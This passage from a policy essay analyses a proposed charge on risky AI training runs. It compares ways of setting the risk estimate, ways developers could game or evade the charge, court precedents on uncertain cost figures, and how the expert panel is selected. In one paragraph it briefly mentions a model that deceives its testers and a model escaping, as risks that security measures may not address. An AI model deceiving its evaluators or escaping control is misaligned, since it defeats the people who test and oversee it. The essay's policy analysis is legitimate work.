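Developers might also spend money to lower the panel's estimates. This is conjecture, since no such charge exists yet, but the incentive would be large. If the charge were based on the mean, lowering the estimate of one of the ten most worried experts from 70% to 26% would save a developer $361 million per run, enough to endow a research institute. Without bribing anyone, a company could fund people who already believe the risk is low, and in a few years more of them would qualify for the panel. If the charge were based on the 95th percentile, it would be more profitable to get a few of the most worried experts disqualified.

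Companies would also lobby over the rules. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower effective tax rates. They point out that AI companies are rich and technically sophisticated, while the people a tax would benefit are scattered. A developer could save more by lobbying quietly to change how the law defines an expert than by campaigning publicly against the charge.

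Staff with high estimates might come under pressure to keep quiet, though this too is conjecture. If the charge were based on the highest credible estimate, and that was 7 in a million, one engineer's memo putting the run's risk at 20 in a million could raise the bill from $57.4 billion to $164 billion. Managers would have a strong reason to discourage such memos, and the company could lose the warnings it most needs. The incentive would be weaker if the charge were based on the mean, and very small if it were based on the median. Rewards for whistleblowers would help, but it would be better if the bill didn't depend so heavily on whether one person speaks up.

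### Splitting runs, moving abroad and leaving the market

A charge in strict proportion to risk gives developers no reason to split a training run, since they would pay as much for two halves as for the whole. Under Trout's compute threshold, if a run just above the threshold incurs a charge of $4.1 billion, a developer could avoid all of it by dividing the work into two smaller runs below the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that customers could spread a training run across several data centres or cloud providers to evade rules, much as money launderers split up transactions. A regulator could reduce the incentive to split runs by adding together all the computing that goes into one model and charging only for the part above the threshold.

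Moving abroad is a bigger problem because the danger is global. If moving the run to a country with no charge costs $10 billion, the developer stays when the charge is based on the median or the mean, because safeguards and the charge together cost it $3.6 billion or $7.3 billion. With the 95th percentile they would cost $17.2 billion, so it moves, buys none of the safeguards and leaves everyone facing the full risk. The 95th percentile would lead to the safest run if developers had to stay, but it leads to the most dangerous one when they can leave. These costs are invented, but Faivre and Cen expect AI taxes to make some companies shift their computing to other states or countries.

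A government could collect the charge when a developer sells access to its model in the country, wherever the model was trained. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument for taxing tokens at the point of sale, which captures value where people use AI instead of where companies host it. A token tax would depend on how much a model is used, not on how dangerous it is, but a country with a large market could require developers to prove they had paid the risk charge before selling anything there. A developer that trained a dangerous model abroad and used it only internally would still avoid the charge.

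Some companies would drop out. Trout predicts that if the law let developers meet an insurance requirement through "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, the largest developers would do so and the rest would struggle to find cover. Any large upfront payment could have a similar effect, because rich companies can raise the money more easily.

A charge can drive out a careful developer while a careless one stays. Suppose a small developer has a run worth $10 billion and has cut its risk to a quarter of the usual level, while a large developer has a run worth $60 billion and has taken no precautions. If charges are based on each run's own risk, the small developer owes $3.3 billion under the mean estimate and the large one owes $13.3 billion, so both go ahead. Under the 95th percentile they owe $14.4 billion and $57.4 billion, so only the large developer goes ahead.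 A flat levy of $13.3 billion on each would also stop only the small developer.

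## Which choice could be defended as legitimate?

A developer billed $57.4 billion will ask why the government didn't use the estimate that would have made the bill $4.1 billion. An economist's answer about expected harm may be correct but still not satisfy the company, or the voters who could elect a legislature that repeals the charge.

Four tests of legitimacy seem reasonable. Officials should be able to justify their figure with reasons that don't depend on one camp's view of AI. They should charge equally dangerous runs the same amount, whoever owns them, and judge AI by the same standard as pandemics or reactor accidents. No small group should be able to move the charge very far by answering the survey dishonestly or by choosing who answers it. Finally, the figure should survive a lawsuit.

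American courts can overturn an agency's decision if they find it arbitrary. *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change* (2022) describes this review as ideally combining reason-giving with political accountability. Courts demand a detailed justification and judge whether the agency's choice was reasonable. Congress could avoid such review by writing the dollar amounts into a statute, but it would more likely leave the yearly estimate to an agency.

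### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, implies that none of the four base estimates could pass the test of public reasons. They start from the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could provide that explanation.

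A forecaster can use induction, as car insurers do when they look up the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but a forecaster can't tell from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a huge one should occur. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

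That leaves subjective judgment, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a record can't help here. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. You would need about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or a trillion with squared errors, to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster score higher. A forecaster's record therefore won't reveal that they say 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

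Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining many forecasts doesn't help either, because it only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Narayanan and Kapoor likewise tell policymakers to ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers. These objections would rule out every charge in the worked example.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can verify these estimates, but their thought experiment also applies to forecasts that are too low. If a forecaster says one in a trillion when the truth is one in a million, nobody will discover the error unless the catastrophe happens, and after an extinction nobody would be left to discover it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss why forecasts might be too high. They leave out why forecasts might be too low, on the grounds that people who want restrictions must justify them.

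In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on those who would ignore a risk, arguing that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Price accepts that the probabilities in such decisions are often imprecise and disputed, but sees no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself a choice.

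Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers later surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about one in 100. There had been too few launches to determine the actual risk, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

A government that charges less than $10 million for the run in the example, or nothing, is acting as if the total risk were below 0.012%, a tenth of what the sceptics in the structured debate believed. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that leaving people alone is the default in a free society and needs no probability estimate to justify it. That argument is strong against a ban but weaker against a charge, because the developer can pay it and go ahead. It also doesn't account for the 8.2 billion people who would bear the risk without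 having agreed to it.

Price's principle doesn't determine how much to charge, though. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The run in the example adds a risk of one in two million even on the median estimate. If the ceiling applies to each run, it supports prohibiting the run rather than taxing it.

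Price also considers the objection that a principle like this would forbid almost anything, since someone can always describe a big enough disaster. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of the total risk but not of the risk from a single run. A charge deals with the objection better, because the value of the harm is fixed. If that value is $8,200 trillion, the charge on a run with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone would be $8,200.

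### Charging for smaller harms

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They don't propose a charge, but one that followed their advice would cover smaller harms that people can count. (A reader of their essay replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.)

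The charge might be based on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports 35% for the public. Using this question would leave little dispute about the base estimate, because the medians are within a factor of two of each other. And since no probability can exceed 100%, a charge based on an upper bound could be at most 1.6 times one based on the experts' median.

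Most of the charge would also disappear. A 62% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $62 billion. If the run in the example accounted for one part in 100,000 of that, it would owe $620,000 instead of $4.1 billion. Even the $620,000 is uncertain, because the question covers two different harms, deaths and damage. Fifty deaths at $11.8 million each come to $590 million, and a charge based on that would be about $3,700. A regulator would have to ask about the two harms separately.

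The case for collecting money in advance is also weakest for harms of this size. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, so it could pay for a $100 billion accident after a court ordered it to. Smaller developers couldn't, and victims might struggle to prove which company's model was responsible, so an advance charge would still help somewhat.

How much such a charge would reduce the risk of extinction depends on whether precautions against the smaller event also work against extinction. The panel's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Better security could also make it harder for a model to escape or for someone to steal it. But checking the software that runs a power grid would probably do little to stop a model that deceives its testers.

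Shendruk would rather look at harms that have already happened, and points to the AI Incident Database, which lists over 1,600 alleged harms and near misses. The entries include a self-driving car hitting a child and a scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. People submit incidents by hand, mostly from public reports, so the count is very incomplete. A charge based on this count would give companies a reason to keep incidents quiet, unless the law also punished them for doing so.

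### What courts have accepted

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration once set fuel economy standards for light trucks using a cost-benefit analysis that gave no value to lower carbon emissions. It said that published estimates of the damage from emissions varied too widely. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the agency's lawyers argued that assigning no value was different from assigning a value of zero, but the Ninth Circuit judges wrote that they "fail to see the difference".

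The court gave several reasons for calling the agency's decision to leave out a value for carbon emissions arbitrary. The agency's lawyer had admitted that the range of values began at $3 per ton of carbon. The agency had also put a dollar value on other uncertain effects, including noise, congestion and energy security. And the omission was large enough to matter, since one group calculated that a value of $50 per ton could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, when the standards were rising by only 1.5 over the whole period. The court ordered the agency to include a value but didn't say which one.

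An agency required to charge for AI risk would therefore find it hard to justify a charge of zero by citing disagreement among experts. The precedent is weaker for AI than it looks, because published estimates of AI risk start at zero, but the agency would still have to explain why it ignored all the higher ones. The $50 figure was an average from 28 peer-reviewed studies, which slightly supports using the mean, but nothing in the ruling would exclude a median.

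In *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States*, makers of commercial refrigerators challenged an efficiency standard that relied on the federal carbon values. They repeated the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the government hadn't named the people who did the analysis, that nobody had peer-reviewed the inputs, and that the damage formulas were arbitrary. The Department of Energy acknowledged the limits of the estimates, cited supporting letters and an interagency report, and used the figures without answering each objection. The court upheld the standard in 2016, finding that the department had "acted in a manner worthy of our deference", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*.

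The court also let the department count benefits to the whole world while counting only national costs, which would help an agency that wanted to count all 8.2 billion lives. But the carbon values came from models that outsiders could inspect, while the AI figures come mostly from people's judgment. A judge who had read Narayanan and Kapoor might be less willing to accept them. Other courts have since ruled against the carbon values used under both Trump and Biden.

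Cautious figures have had mixed results in court. In the fuel economy case, the safety administration estimated that making trucks lighter had no net effect on deaths at about 3,900 pounds. It added roughly 1,000 pounds for statistical uncertainty and considered weight reductions only for trucks above 5,000 pounds. The Ninth Circuit called this a close question but let the cutoff stand because the agency had explained where the margin came from.

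In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington was much less tolerant of pessimistic assumptions. The National Marine Fisheries Service had used them to estimate how many endangered right whales lobster fishing would harm. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, Judge Ginsburg wrote for the court that the agency may not resolve uncertainty in an endangered species' favour by relying on worst cases. The law required it to determine what was likely. ELR's *Maine Lobstermen's Ass'n v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) quotes the court's objection to "pessimistic assumptions to benefit a favored side".

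That ruling interprets one statute, and Congress could still require a charge on AI risk to use an upper-bound estimate. But if Congress told an agency to charge for "expected" or "likely" harm, the agency probably couldn't choose an upper bound on its own, and an estimate raised to account for ambiguity would face the same objection. In 2024 the Supreme Court also stopped lower courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress should therefore state in the law which estimate the charge must be based on.

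All of these cases concern standards and permits. Judges may look harder at an estimate that produces a bill for billions of dollars.

### Who chooses the experts?

A court would probably not examine the panel's membership closely, and an official who controls the membership can control the charge. The hypothetical panel of 100 in the previous section had 40 experts who put the risk at 1%, 20 at 5%, 30 at 26% and 10 at 70%. If officials could replace six members, a worried official could swap six at 1% for people who are certain of catastrophe, and an official who dislikes the charge could swap six at 70% for people who say 1%.

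| Base estimate | Original charge | Six worried replacements | Six sceptical replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Mean | $13.3 billion | $18.2 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Ambiguity-averse figure | $22.1 billion | $30.9 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Upper bound (95th percentile) | $57.4 billion | $82.0 billion | $21.3 billion |

The officials could also shift the median. With 11 replacements instead of six, the worried official could raise the median charge to $21.3 billion, and the other could cut it to $820 million.

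Even an honest official has to rely on a biased pool of forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. The choice of pool matters a lot. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their expert panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders say about imminent superintelligence.

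One remedy is to publish the qualifications for membership, let anyone who meets them register, and draw the panel by lot. Nobody could then pack the panel, but the charge would still depend partly on chance. If the whole pool had the same mix of opinions as the panel of 100, the luck of the draw would typically move the mean charge by about $1.7 billion in either direction. The median and the 95th percentile would usually stay the same, but each would jump in roughly one draw in 18.

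### Should the public's estimates count?

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would make developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view and 8% think AI is developing too slowly. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people want to slow AI down but not stop it.

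None of these answers is a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute did ask the public for a probability, and the 35% it got for the smaller event was about half the experts' figure, so a worried public doesn't necessarily give high estimates. The public's estimates for extinction also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2022 tournament's surveys, rewording it would have cut the charge for the example run from $1.6 billion to less than $3,000.

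I would leave the public's estimates out of the base estimate and let voters, through the legislature, decide the questions of value, such as how much a life is worth, whether foreigners count, and how much extra to charge for a disputed risk. Voters may also have a view on which disasters to include. Quinnipiac University found that 52% of respondents are more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% are more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. A charge that covered loss of control but not misuse would therefore leave out the risk that concerns most respondents more.

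Polls give less guidance about who should run the scheme. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, reported in *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) that the public's top choices for deciding on the development of advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. In a Fox News poll, 28% of voters favoured oversight by the tech industry itself, 26% by state governments, 24% by Congress and 11% by the president. With opinion this divided, letting several bodies each nominate part of the pool might help.

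### The charge of regulatory capture

Developers would be involved in any such scheme, since they know the most about their models. Many people will distrust the scheme because of that involvement. Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan Dario Amodei published in November 2026 "regulatory capture". The phrase means that companies have shaped regulation to serve themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Amodei's plan includes no risk charge, but a leading developer that supported one would face the same accusation.

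It would be partly justified for a flat charge. A bill for $13.3 billion is 0.8% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, but 27% of the value of a company worth $50 billion. A higher base estimate would widen this gap, and a leading developer might well support using the 95th percentile if it expected its rivals to drop out. If the charge depended on each run's own risk, and the smaller company's run were a tenth as dangerous, that company would pay $1.33 billion, or 2.7% of its value.

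A rule's fairness is better judged by who would pay under it, who would pick the panel, and whether the developers' own answers count. The motives of the people proposing it are a poor guide. Developers could give evidence to the panel without having a vote on it.

### The complaints against each base estimate

A company billed on the basis of the mean can object that a few alarmed people are responsible for much of the charge. On the panel of 100, the ten members at 70% account for $5.7 billion of the $13.3 billion, and 60 members think the bill is at least three times too high. The government can answer that it doesn't know which experts are right, so it treated each as equally likely to be right. Accepting that reason doesn't require anyone to share the worried experts' view of AI. The mean also treats AI like other hazards, since American officials have used averages for carbon and reactor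 safety. Its main weakness is that members can exaggerate, which the government could limit by requiring them to publish their reasons or by using a fixed percentile close to the mean.

The median has the opposite problem, in that it might wrong the people exposed to the risk. They could point out that 40 of the 100 experts say 26% or more, and that the charge would be the same if all 40 said 90%. If officials use means for other hazards, an expected death from AI would also count for less than a third as much as one from a reactor accident. In the median's favour, no company could complain that most experts think it is paying too much. The median is also the hardest of the four to manipulate, and a legislature that doubts whether a charge would survive its first election might reasonably care more about that than about accuracy.

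If the charge is based on the upper bound, 90 of the 100 experts think the company is paying at least two and a half times too much. It is hard to give the company a reason it should accept, and the best available is Price's argument about the consequences of errors. That argument justifies some caution, but not letting about six panel members determine the charge. The upper bound is easier to defend if the company gets the excess back when it shows that its model is safe, and if Congress has clearly authorised using the upper bound.

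The ambiguity-averse figure depends on going a fifth of the way from the mean to the 95th percentile, a fraction that no expert can derive. Going only a tenth of the way would cut the charge from $22.1 billion to $17.7 billion. A legislature could respond that income tax rates have no scientific derivation either, and that deciding how cautious to be is its job. The rule at least keeps that decision separate from the experts' estimates, so voters can see it and change it. It would be much harder to defend if the legislature applied it only to AI, because experts disagree just as much about research on pandemic viruses.
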